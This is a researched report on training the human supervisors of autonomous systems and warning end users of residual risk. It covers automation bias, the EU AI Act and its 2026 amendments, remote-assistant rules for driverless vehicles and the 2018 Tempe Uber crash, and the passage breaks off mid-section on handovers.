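# Training the human supervisors of autonomous systems and informing end users of the risks

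## What supervisors and end users are asked to do

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task for some time without a person directing each step. Examples include autopilots, chemical plant controllers, ventilators that set their own oxygen level and robots that carry linen around a hospital. Most still depend on people. A supervisor is assigned to watch the system and intervene when needed. End users use the system or work beside it, as nurses, patients and passengers do. A driver who has switched on partial automation is both a supervisor and an end user.

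The developer makes the system and puts it on the market. The deployer, such as an airline or a hospital, puts it to work and usually employs the supervisors. Before deployment, the developer should have designed some dangers away and added protective devices, such as automatic stops, against others. People have to deal with the risk that remains, called the residual risk. Supervisors are trained to do this, and end users get risk information, which means all the instructions, labels, warnings and on-screen messages that tell people about residual risk and safe use. Many systems reach the market on the condition that both the training and the information are in place.

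### Supervisory control

Engineers call the supervisor's work supervisory control. The person sets the goals, and the machine handles the moment-to-moment work. The idea owes most to Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army report on air defense, traces it to space flight. A radio command can take minutes or hours to reach a distant spacecraft, so nobody on the ground can steer it in real time. Sheridan therefore proposed splitting control between the people on the ground and the systems on board. In the definition the report quotes, operators are "continually programming and receiving information from a computer", which runs the process through its own sensors and actuators.

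Sheridan divided the supervisor's part into five tasks, which an airline flight illustrates fairly well. The pilots plan when they choose a route and a fuel load. They "teach" (Sheridan's word for instructing) when they enter the route into the flight computer. They monitor when they compare what the aircraft does with what they expected. They intervene when they give the computer new instructions or take the controls themselves. They learn from what they observe, so a pilot who has watched the autopilot in rough air has a better idea of what it will do next time. The tasks run in nested loops. Monitoring repeats on its own, an intervention usually leads back to new instructions, and the pilots use what they learn in the next plan.

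The number of tasks varies slightly between lists. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, listed six, treating the discovery that the machine has failed or finished as a separate step after monitoring. A short essay by Sheridan, in *Automation*, also lists six, but makes diagnosis a separate task. The longer lists have some merit, because looking at a display is different from realizing that something is wrong.

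The Patriot air-defense missile system, one of the cases behind the Army report, shows why the difference matters. In both Gulf wars, Patriot automatically and successfully engaged ballistic missiles while operators monitored it. It also engaged friendly forces an "unacceptable number" of times, which Hawley and colleagues attribute to the system misclassifying what it was tracking. Such an error is a silent failure, meaning the system neither detects nor reports it, so a supervisor has to notice it unprompted.

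### In the loop and on the loop

Sheridan also ranked automation on a ten-level scale, from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the person altogether. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level 6, the operator has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer goes ahead. These levels are only one step apart on the scale, but Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that they differ in kind. When a person is *in the loop*, nothing happens without that person's contribution. When a person is *on the loop*, the system runs by default, and the person can redirect or stop it. If the person fell asleep, the work would stop in the first case but continue in the second.

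According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), supervisors can approve each decision when there are long gaps between decisions, as in planning a trajectory, while watching the system is better suited to work that moves too fast for a human decision at every step or does not need one.

Most supervisors are sometimes in the loop and sometimes on it. An airline pilot is on the loop in cruise, since the autopilot holds height and course whether or not the pilot reacts. The pilot is in the loop for the descent, because a typical airliner stays at its cruising height until a pilot selects a lower one.

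*Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes "operation by consent" from two higher levels of automation in nuclear plants. Under operation by consent, a computerized procedure runs a set sequence of steps and then stops for the operator. Under "operation by exception", the automation does everything except in specified circumstances, when operators must approve the critical decisions. Under "autonomous operation", the automation does everything, and operators monitor it and act as backup where they can.

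Clinicians also supervise autonomous systems. *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), covers devices that measure a patient and adjust the treatment themselves, such as anesthesia machines, ventilators, and insulin delivery systems. A clinician supervising one of these devices is on the loop, whereas a doctor using prescribing software is in the loop, because the software may warn against a drug but only the doctor can order it.

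Being in the loop is often no safer than being on the loop. A person who must approve every output may come to approve them all routinely, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) notes that such rubber-stamping "supplies no oversight at all". Being on the loop has a different weakness. Baum and Laux observe that a supervisor who watches carefully and rightly leaves the system alone makes no causal difference to what it does on that occasion. The day's results would be the same if the supervisor had been daydreaming, so an employer can't judge how well a supervisor watches from a run of good days.

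### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of why supervising automation is hard, is mainly about process plants. It begins with a designer who regards operators as unreliable and would like to do without them. The designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator the rest, which can be an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. Usually the operator has to monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, take over or call someone who can.

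To take over from an automated system, operators need manual skill and knowledge of the process, and automation erodes both. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Skill fades without use, so an operator who has spent years watching may be inexperienced again. Knowledge of the process also fades, because people recall best what they use often, and it grows only when they try things and see the results. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

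Operators also need to know what the process is doing right now. Manual operators might arrive a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to take over in a hurry has no time to do this. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than ordinary running required, even though their own skill has declined.

Monitoring is also difficult. Citing earlier laboratory work, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for only about half an hour. Automatic alarms can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Some plants make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that plants install computers because they make certain decisions better than people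 can, then give people what Bainbridge called the "impossible task" of checking those decisions.

The paper concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. The "may" matters because the paper bases its argument on other people's studies and has no experiment of its own. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) restates the conclusion without that qualification and pairs it with a similar paradox from Hancock (2021): supervision is monotonous and dulls vigilance, but a crisis then calls for a fast and skilled response.

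Bainbridge also allowed for exceptions. Operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice in their normal work. At one plant, the operators arranged their own practice by switching the process to manual on night shifts when management wasn't there. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system can shut itself down, so nobody needs to take over quickly. Unlike an aircraft in midair, a robot in a corridor can stop. This removes a good part of the problem, but only for trouble that the robot detects.

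### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency is checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. A plant operator who has never seen a level controller fail, and who goes whole shifts without checking the gauge, is complacent if the controller goes wrong every few weeks. If it failed once a century, the same habit might be sensible. FDA defines the term more loosely, as less regular or less vigilant monitoring that comes from a lower suspicion of error, which would cover almost anyone who relaxes around a dependable machine. The comparison with actual reliability is worth keeping, since no supervisor can check everything.

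Automation bias is letting an automated aid replace one's own checking, as when a nurse reads the monitor and stops looking at the patient. It produces two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the system raised no alarm. For example, a doctor may order two drugs that interact dangerously and not notice because the software shows no alert. A commission error is following a system's wrong recommendation, as when a doctor leaves out a safe drug that the patient needs because the software flagged it.

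In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 Australian medical students prescribe for nine simulated patients, each with one error planted in the list of drugs. Students missed the error in 49% of cases without alerts, 8% with correct alerts, and 78% when the alerts were on but failed to flag it. False alerts led them to withhold a safe drug in 64% of cases, against 7% without alerts. The researchers had told the students beforehand that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference.

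The participants were students, few of whom had any training in such software, and it misled them in three cases out of nine, far more often than a hospital would expect. The percentages won't carry over to working doctors, but the tendency probably does. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, reports both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices.

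### Training and risk information

Training builds supervisors' skill. Because the deployer knows who the supervisors are, it can watch how they handle a simulated failure, give them more practice and keep them off duty until they pass.

Risk information has to reach people the developer may never meet. Some are staff who could attend a briefing. Others are patients on their first day, or visitors who will walk past the machine once and never open a manual. Nobody can require these patients and visitors to read anything or test whether they understood it, so the material has to be clear to someone who is busy and doesn't know the machine.

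Supervisors and end users both need to know the system's operating limits, the conditions under which it was designed and tested to work. If a developer has tested a hospital robot only on dry floors, its supervisor needs to know when to distrust it, and a nurse using it needs to know not to send it through a spill.

### A hospital with 20 robots

In an invented example, a hospital uses robots to carry supplies between departments. When a robot can't proceed, it stops and signals the supervisor for help. Very occasionally, a robot fails to detect a person in its path and raises no alarm.

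| Quantity | Figure | Working |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 20 | |
| Operating time | 10 hours a day | |
| Trips, all robots together | 120 an hour, or 1,200 a day | 120 × 10 |
| Supervisors | 1 on duty, from a pool of 5 | |
| Requests for help | 40 an hour | 20 robots × 2 an hour each |
| Time spent on requests | 30 minutes in every hour | 40 × 45 seconds |
| Silent failures | 1 in 12,000 trips, or one every 10 days | 12,000 ÷ 1,200 |
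| Silent failures on any given supervisor's watch | one every 50 days | 10 days × 5 supervisors |

The supervisor is in the loop for requests, because a robot that asks for help waits for an answer, and on the loop for everything else. The requests are frequent enough to keep supervisors in good practice at answering them, much as Bainbridge's frequent alarms would. In 50 days, each supervisor works about 100 hours, answers some 4,000 requests and meets one silent failure. From answering the requests, supervisors learn to expect a robot in trouble to ask for help, which is the wrong lesson for the one case where it doesn't.

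One in 50 days is also an average. If the failures fall at random, more than a third of supervisors will have none in any given 50 days. Supervisors spend half their time on requests, so about half of the failures will happen while they are busy with another robot. Even when the supervisor is free, the failure involves only one of 20 robots, and if the person in the corridor simply steps aside, the supervisor may never find out that anything went wrong. Without practice or feedback, supervisors cannot learn to catch these failures on the job, so they need training. The person in the corridor is much closer to the robot than the supervisor is, and needs to know that it may not have detected them.

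## Who must train supervisors and inform users

A training course for the supervisors of the hospital's robots needs knowledge from both the developer and the hospital. The developer knows how the robots fail because it built and tested them, while the hospital knows its corridors, its shift patterns and the five people who will supervise. Usually the developer supplies the instructions, the operating limits and an account of known failures, and the deployer chooses the supervisors, trains them and informs everyone else in the building. A regulator may add requirements, by licensing each supervisor or by setting conditions for the company that employs them.

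When these parties divide the work, some training and warnings never get delivered. Suppose the developer's manual says that only trained staff may supervise the fleet, and an installer spends an afternoon showing the five supervisors how to answer requests for help. The hospital counts that afternoon as the training, but the developer meant it as an introduction to the screens and expected the hospital to rehearse emergencies. Nobody has told the supervisors about the silent failures, because the developer recorded their rate in a safety file and never passed it on. An inspector who checks the paperwork will find a genuine manual and a signed attendance sheet, neither of which reveals these gaps. Visitors may be told even less, because the hospital may assume that the developer's sticker on the robot is enough.

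A private driver who supervises partial automation has no employer to provide training. The carmaker provides a manual, and the state licensed the driver after a test of ordinary driving.

A shared list, which the law rarely requires, would prevent much of this. It would include everything a supervisor has to know and the name of whoever teaches each item, and both sides would agree on it before the machines arrive.

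### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides the duties in a similar way for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as in recruitment or law enforcement, or because it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment. The Act calls the developer the "provider".

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that cover, among other things, known risks and the arrangements for human oversight. The instructions are for the deployer, so a hospital could receive a thorough manual while its patients receive no information.

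In its current text, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires a system to be designed so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limits well enough to spot anomalies, and can interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override it, bring it to a safe stop, and stay aware of their own tendency toward automation bias. The provider can build the necessary measures into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Most training would be among the measures the deployer carries out.

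The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and support them in it. Authority matters in practice because a supervisor who has to phone a manager before stopping the fleet has been trained to make a decision that someone else makes. Deployers must also monitor the system in use, report serious incidents to the provider, and suspend use if they have reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk. Without such reports, a provider may never hear of failures that its own tests missed.

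Article 26 sets no syllabus, minimum hours or test. It also lets deployers organize their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. The legal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the Act for dividing responsibility unevenly and focusing on providers in a way that doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The criticism seems right, at least about context, because a provider can warn about over-reliance in the manual, but the hospital decides how many robots one person supervises and for how long. Awareness is also a weak remedy, since many of the medical students in the prescribing experiment followed wrong alerts despite a warning.

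The Act requires less for end users. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and deployers of some systems must tell people that the system is helping to make decisions about them. A deployer can give either notice without explaining what might go wrong.

### What the EU changed in July 2026

The EU postponed most of these duties before they took effect, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act and has been in force since July 27, 2026.

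| Subject | Original Act | As amended |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Take measures to ensure "a sufficient level" | Take measures to "support the development" of it |
| High-risk by use (Annex III) | Duties start August 2, 2026 | Duties start December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk through a regulated product (Annex I) | Duties start August 2, 2027 | Duties start August 2, 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | The Act applies directly | Requirements come through the Machinery Regulation |

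Article 4 covers every AI system, high-risk or not, and has applied since February 2025. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff" and of others who operate or use the systems on their behalf. They still have to take account of what those people already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect. Under a new sentence, nobody has to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The EU said it made the change because the stricter duty didn't suit every kind of organization and burdened small firms most.

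According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), organizations should document their training but need not certify each person's competence. The firm adds that deployers of high-risk systems must do more under Article 26. That article will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, a deployer can probably meet the Act's only general training duty without checking whether anyone learned from the training.

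Some systems will be exempt for longer. If the first unit of a model reached the EU market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules don't cover any unit of that model, including those sold later, until the design changes significantly. A private company that buys an unchanged 2027 model in 2029 could therefore receive it without Article 13 instructions, and would have no duty under Article 26 to train anyone. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

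### Delivery robots as machinery

The hospital's robots are machines, so they fall under a different law. The amendment leaves only a few provisions of the AI Act in force for high-risk AI in machinery, and Articles 4, 13, 14 and 26 are not among them. The European Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. The European Union's list of AI Act provisions that these requirements must reflect includes Articles 13 and 14 but omits Article 26, which requires deployers to assign trained people.

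The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from January 20, 2027. It requires manufacturers to supply instructions for use, inform users of residual risks and indicate whether users need any particular training. The developer will therefore have to tell the hospital that supervisors need training, but the regulation doesn't require the hospital to provide it. The EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work requires employers to train workers when they introduce new equipment, but mainly for the workers' own safety. A hospital might comply by teaching porters to keep clear of the robots, without ever having the supervisor practice protecting a patient.

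### Three ways to regulate supervisors

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues each airline pilot a certificate, with a separate rating for each type of large aircraft, and the airline adds its own training. The advantage is that the FAA, rather than the employer, decides who is qualified. It sets the same minimum for every airline and can suspend a pilot whom an employer would rather keep. Pilots also have a reason to refuse unsafe instructions, because they could lose their certificates. The system works partly because thousands of pilots fly the same few types of aircraft. A robot supervisor may use software that only one company has and that changes several times a year, so a government examiner would struggle to keep up.

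The FAA's proposed Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight, takes the opposite approach. A company would need a permit or certificate, and would appoint an operations supervisor responsible for the whole operation and flight coordinators to oversee the flights. The company would train these people itself, and they would not need individual pilot certificates. The proposal, published in August 2025, was still under review in early December 2026. The argument for it is that these drones largely fly themselves, so traditional piloting skill matters less, and that the company knows its own system best. But the company would also decide whether its own trainees pass, and it loses money on each one it fails. Much would depend on how often the FAA inspected the training and whether its inspectors watched anyone do the job.

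California chose something in between. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on April 28, 2026, and the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) sets out the two jobs they regulate:

- A remote driver carries out "real-time performance of part or all of the dynamic driving task", which means steering, braking and so on, from somewhere other than the driver's seat.
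- A remote assistant can "provide information or advice to an autonomous vehicle to facilitate trip continuation" when it meets a situation it can't manage, or can alert it to the need to fall back to a safe state. An assistant can also give the vehicle a revised goal, but does not drive it.

After industry comments, the California DMV aligned both definitions with those of SAE International, the engineering standards body (*Final Statement of Reasons*).

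Both groups must hold a valid driver's license and be able to immobilize the vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from police or firefighters. Assistants must be trained and certified for their assigned task, and the manufacturer must identify them to the DMV. "Remote operators", by which the California State Assembly apparently means remote drivers, must also have held a license for three years, with no penalty points for negligent driving. The company must remove them at once if they no longer qualify. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour period on duty, while those who drive lighter vehicles have no such limit.

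The license requirement is the weakest part. A license shows that someone can drive a car, not that they can judge a blocked street through a vehicle's cameras. It may not even show that they know the local traffic rules, because the DMV has confirmed that a foreign license counts. The training requirement is closer to the job, but the Assembly's paper mentions no state exam to go with it.

For a fleet like the hospital's, company training with outside inspection is probably the most a regulator could manage. Individual licenses make more sense once many people do nearly the same job with nearly the same equipment.

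### Senator Markey's inquiry

On February 3, 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent seven driverless-vehicle companies 14 questions about their remote assistants. Markey's office published the replies together in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, which begins with Interiano (2026). The table draws on those replies and, for Motional's licenses, on the office's own report.

| Company | Where assistants work | Driver's license | Training described |
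|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas, Pennsylvania | US | Coursework, shadowing, assisted practice, skill assessments |
| May Mobility | Michigan | US | Multi-day course, simulations, certification, then supervised work with live vehicles |
| Motional | Nevada | US, except a few people with a disability that prevents it | About 60 days of classroom, closed-course and supervised work |
| Nuro | United States | US | "Structured qualification programs", without details |
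| Tesla | Texas, California | US, held for at least three years | Classroom, behind-the-wheel and simulated cases, with sign-off by a team lead |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | US or Philippine | Lectures, shadowing, replays of real events, a test for each type of request, recertification every six months |
| Zoox | United States | US | Training to California's rules and SAE guidance, with more when tools or service areas change |

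These are the companies' own descriptions, and they are hard to compare. Only Motional gave the total length of its training, and no company said how many trainees fail. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work just under seven hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. No company described giving assistants practice in noticing when a vehicle goes wrong but doesn't send a request for help. Most companies insisted that their assistants only advise, but Tesla's can take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour.

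*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's report on the inquiry, found "a patchwork of safety practices" with no federal standards and called on policymakers to act. All seven companies had refused to disclose how often assistants step in. Only Waymo used assistants overseas. They made up about half of its total and held local licenses. Average one-way communication delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. The report's criticism of these delays is the least convincing, since it concedes that no research has established what delay makes remote *assistance* dangerous. Its 300-millisecond benchmark comes from work on remote *driving*.

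The companies' main defense in the letters, which predated the report, was that the vehicle stays in charge and can reject bad advice. Waymo said that it trains its assistants in the Philippines on local road rules and reserves the most complex work, such as dealing with collisions, for a team in the United States. It gave the median delay as 150 milliseconds from its US centers and 250 from abroad, and compared both to the blink of an eye. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, had checked its program against the industry's code of practice. Waymo called the number of times vehicles ask for help a trade secret. It also called the figure "not material" because, it said, the vehicles settle the vast majority of their requests before an assistant answers.

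One incident counts against the claim about bad advice. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo vehicle had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the assistant held a US license and whether a slow connection played a part, but left both questions open. A simpler explanation may be that a vehicle can refuse a suggested path if its sensors detect something in the way, but has much less to check an answer against when it asks a question because it can't interpret what it sees. For questions like that, the assistant's training is a safeguard, whoever is formally in charge of the driving.

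### Seventy agents and 3,000 vehicles

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. The assistants respond to vehicles' requests for help and don't monitor the vehicles. Software sends each request to a free assistant with the right certification, who typically deals with it in seconds and returns to a shared pool. The 70 also include the team that handles collisions, and some of the 3,000 vehicles will be parked or charging at any given moment.

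An assistant's workload depends on how many requests arrive and how long each one takes. The hospital supervisor handles 40 requests an hour, which take up half the time. Waymo has not published its request rate or the time each request takes, and it withheld its operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential. Its 400,000 rides a week come to about 2,400 an hour, or 34 for each assistant on duty. If every ride produced one request that needed a human answer, an assistant would be nearly as busy as the hospital's supervisor. The true rate could be much higher or lower.

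Waymo's assistants are in the loop when they answer requests, but nobody is on the loop to monitor the cars. The assistants would learn of a silent failure only from something like a collision alert or a passenger's call, so training could not make them a safeguard against it.

An average also doesn't show what happens when many vehicles need help at once. During a power cut that knocked out traffic signals in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's vehicles made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, according to the California State Assembly. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Since July 1, 2026, California has required companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds, with staff who know what the vehicle is doing, which in effect requires them to keep enough trained people on duty.

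## Deciding which risks can be left to training and warnings

Before developers plan training or write warnings, they have to decide which dangers they can reasonably leave people to manage. Standards for machinery, medical devices and military systems rank the ways of reducing danger in nearly the same order, called the order of precedence. The developer first tries to design the danger out, then adds protective devices against what is left, and relies on information and training only for the dangers that still remain.

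### The order of precedence

ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, has three steps. A designer might begin by making a robot too light and slow to hurt anyone. Guards and stopping devices come second because, as the component maker IDEC explains, the hazard itself persists and the device can only keep people away from it or halt it. Information for use comes last. ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, follows the same order. Its 2019 edition puts training beside information in the third step, which Medical Device HQ's *How to write instructions for use for medical devices* describes as the least effective. *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, divides the list more finely:

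1. Choose a design that eliminates the hazard.
2. Change the design so that an accident is rarer or less severe.
3. Add engineered features or devices that interrupt an accident as it develops.
4. Add warning devices that alert people to the danger.
5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

The order has been stable. ISO is revising the 2010 edition of ISO 12100, and a third draft came out for comment in the summer of 2026. IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised* reports that the draft adds artificial intelligence and cyber threats to the scope but leaves the three-step diagram unchanged.

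The steps come in this order because each depends more on people than the one before. A slow robot stays slow whether or not anyone is paying attention. A guard works until it breaks or someone takes it off. A warning works only if a person reads it, remembers it and acts on it every time. AcqNotes, a reference site on US defense purchasing, lists staff turnover as another weakness of procedures and training. If two of the hospital's five supervisors resign, the hospital loses their training, but a stopping device stays on the robot.

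A label is far cheaper than a new braking system, which gives developers a reason to rely on warnings. *MIL-STD-882E* lets developers consider cost, but it advises against relying on step 5 alone where an accident could kill or permanently disable someone. AcqNotes gives a stricter version that requires developers to obtain a specific waiver before making a written warning the only protection against such a hazard. Under *MIL-STD-882E*, developers cannot record a hazard as eliminated on the basis of training or warnings.

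### Whether a warning counts as reducing risk

Developers usually score each hazard before and after their safety measures, so they need to know whether a warning may lower the score. ISO 14971 lists information as one way to control risk. In 2010 the European Commission formally objected to the standard, and the 2012 European edition gained annexes on where its text departed from EU law. BSI's *BS EN ISO 14971:2012* (2012), the British printing, argues that telling users about residual risks, as EU law required, can't reduce those risks further, because they are the risks that remain after every control measure. Manufacturers were therefore not to "attribute any additional risk reduction to the information given to the users".

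Disclosing a risk does not reduce it, but giving instructions can. Telling patients that an implant fails once in a thousand cases does not make it fail less often, whereas telling a nurse to clamp a line before disconnecting it can prevent an injury if the nurse does it. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014) allowed manufacturers to count instructions that prevent a hazardous situation as reducing risk, but not disclosure of residual risk. It also told auditors to ask whether the manufacturer had shown that its instructions were effective. Notified bodies, which check medical devices before sale in the EU, wrote the paper with industry associations, whose members stood to gain from a looser rule. The European Commission did not accept the paper.

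Other certifiers differed on the value of warnings. Team-NB (2015), an association of notified bodies, agreed that disclosing a risk does not reduce it but thought that warnings used as a control "may be beneficial". LRQA, a certification company, drew from the annex the rule that a risk score should not be lowered if the only new control is a label or a warning in the instructions.

The law has since changed. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) lists safety information and training as the third way to reduce risk, then separately requires manufacturers to inform users of residual risks. That wording fits the notified bodies' distinction better than it fits the 2012 annex. The regulation doesn't specify how much a warning reduces risk, though, and the safest practice is to assume no reduction until tests show that people follow the warning.

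Even then, a developer can count the same reduction in risk twice. Suppose that only one in ten of the hospital robots' silent failures would cause a collision, because people usually step aside. A developer who lowers that estimate because a sign tells people to step aside would be counting behavior that the one-in-ten figure already includes.

### Checking one hazard at a time

A person may be unable to do what the safety plan requires, even when no better measure exists. To check whether the person can do it, the developer and deployer can write down, for each hazard, what the person must notice, decide and do. They then compare the time between the first sign of trouble and the harm with the time needed to respond. The time needed includes looking in the right place, recognizing the problem, choosing a response, carrying it out and waiting for the machine to react. They also check that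 the person can see or hear the cue from where they actually sit.

The table applies this to two of the hospital supervisor's tasks, using a hypothetical robot moving at one meter a second toward a person five meters away. The two-second response is a guess, which a real project would replace with measurements.

| | Robot stuck at a closed door | Robot fails to detect a person |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A request on the screen | A robot that isn't slowing down |
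| Decide | Whether to reroute it or call a porter | Whether it will still stop by itself |
| Do | Send a new route or make the call | Press stop |
| Time available | Minutes, as the robot has already stopped | 5 seconds |
| Time needed | 45 seconds, plus any wait | 2 seconds, plus the time to find the right robot |
| Cue | A signal that stays until answered | Visible only to someone watching that robot |
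| Can the hospital rely on it? | Yes | No |

The second task is unreliable because the supervisor must first find the right robot among 20. It looks feasible if time is counted from when the supervisor notices the robot, since two seconds is less than five. The cue is also poor, because until quite late a robot that is about to brake looks the same as one that has failed to detect the person.

Measurements should come from ordinary staff in the middle of a shift who don't know what is about to happen. Designers who guess instead of measuring tend to imagine an alert expert. Boeing, for example, assumed that 737 MAX pilots would recognize and correct a malfunction within seconds.

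### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and a supervisor in the driver's seat, whom Uber called a "vehicle operator", was supposed to step in if needed. The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

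| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down toward a phone |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding her past movements at each change |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a bend, and an attentive driver could see her |
| 1.2 | The software recognizes an emergency but holds back from braking for one second, without an alert |
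| 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds as the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour |

Uber had weakened the protections that should have come before the operator, leaving one person as the main protection. It had switched off Volvo's emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Its engineers had added the one-second delay because they feared false alarms, and the software would not brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the collision.

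The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect the pedestrian and begin to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The task therefore narrowly passed the time test. But the operator was streaming a television show on a phone and had looked down toward it for 34% of the time the car was moving.

Lack of training doesn't explain this. Uber's course lasted at least three weeks and included a closed track where motorized dummies stood in for pedestrians, including jaywalkers. Trainees had to pass a written test and a driving test, then work with a mentor. The NTSB ruled out the operator's experience and knowledge of the system as factors, so more lessons on how the car worked would probably have made no difference.

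Supervision of the operators was much weaker. Company rules banned phones and required operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel. Cameras faced the operators, but managers seldom watched the recordings, and the investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of this operator before the crash. In the 11 months to February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, which should have worried the company given how few checks it made. It retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine.

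Until the fall of 2017, Uber had also put a second person in each car to log events on a laptop. After a new tablet made logging simpler, Uber dropped that role, which let it run more cars. According to the NTSB, the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard. A second person might have seen the pedestrian, and would have discouraged the operator from watching television.

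The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. In *Death By Uber 4*, a human-factors critique, Green finds this ranking inexplicable because the operator had completed the route 72 times without incident and a loss of vigilance was inevitable. "Inevitable" is a slight overstatement, since the operator chose to stream a show. But Green's argument is stronger on prevention, because the NTSB itself wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures and cited research going back decades.

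Uber's changes largely followed the order of precedence. When testing resumed in December 2018, the cars drove at no more than 25 miles an hour, Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and Uber's own software no longer delayed emergency braking. Uber also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds. In the company's simulation of the crash, newer software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the pedestrian.

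### How process plants score an operator's response

Chemical plants use layer of protection analysis to estimate human reliability in numbers. An analyst estimates how often something will start to go wrong, then multiplies by the chance that each independent safeguard fails when needed. Suppose a faulty valve would overfill a tank once in ten years. If the operator fails to act on a high-level alarm one time in ten, overfills drop to one in 100 years. Adding an automatic shutoff that fails one time in 100 would reduce them to one in 10,000 years.

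Analysts usually assume that an operator will fail to respond correctly to at least one alarm in ten, so they credit the response with reducing the risk tenfold at most. They give this credit only if the alarm doesn't depend on the equipment that has failed, calls for a clear action that the operator has practiced, and leaves enough time to act, often 10 minutes or more, although companies set their own minimums. They generally give no extra credit for a second alarm at the same desk, because an operator who is out of the room or overwhelmed will miss both.

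The tenfold figure is a cautious convention, and a good crew on a quiet day may do much better. It mainly serves to stop a design team from meeting a risk target on paper by assuming a near-perfect operator. The operator in Tempe would have earned no credit under these rules, because the only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The hospital supervisor would earn none for silent failures, because they trigger no alarm.

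### Handing control to a person

Taking over a moving machine is harder than pressing a stop button. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers such handovers as part of a University of York method for building the case that an autonomous system is safe. Version 1.1, issued in July 2026, mainly changed the stage on verification, so its advice on handovers is probably much the same as in the first version, issued in 2022.

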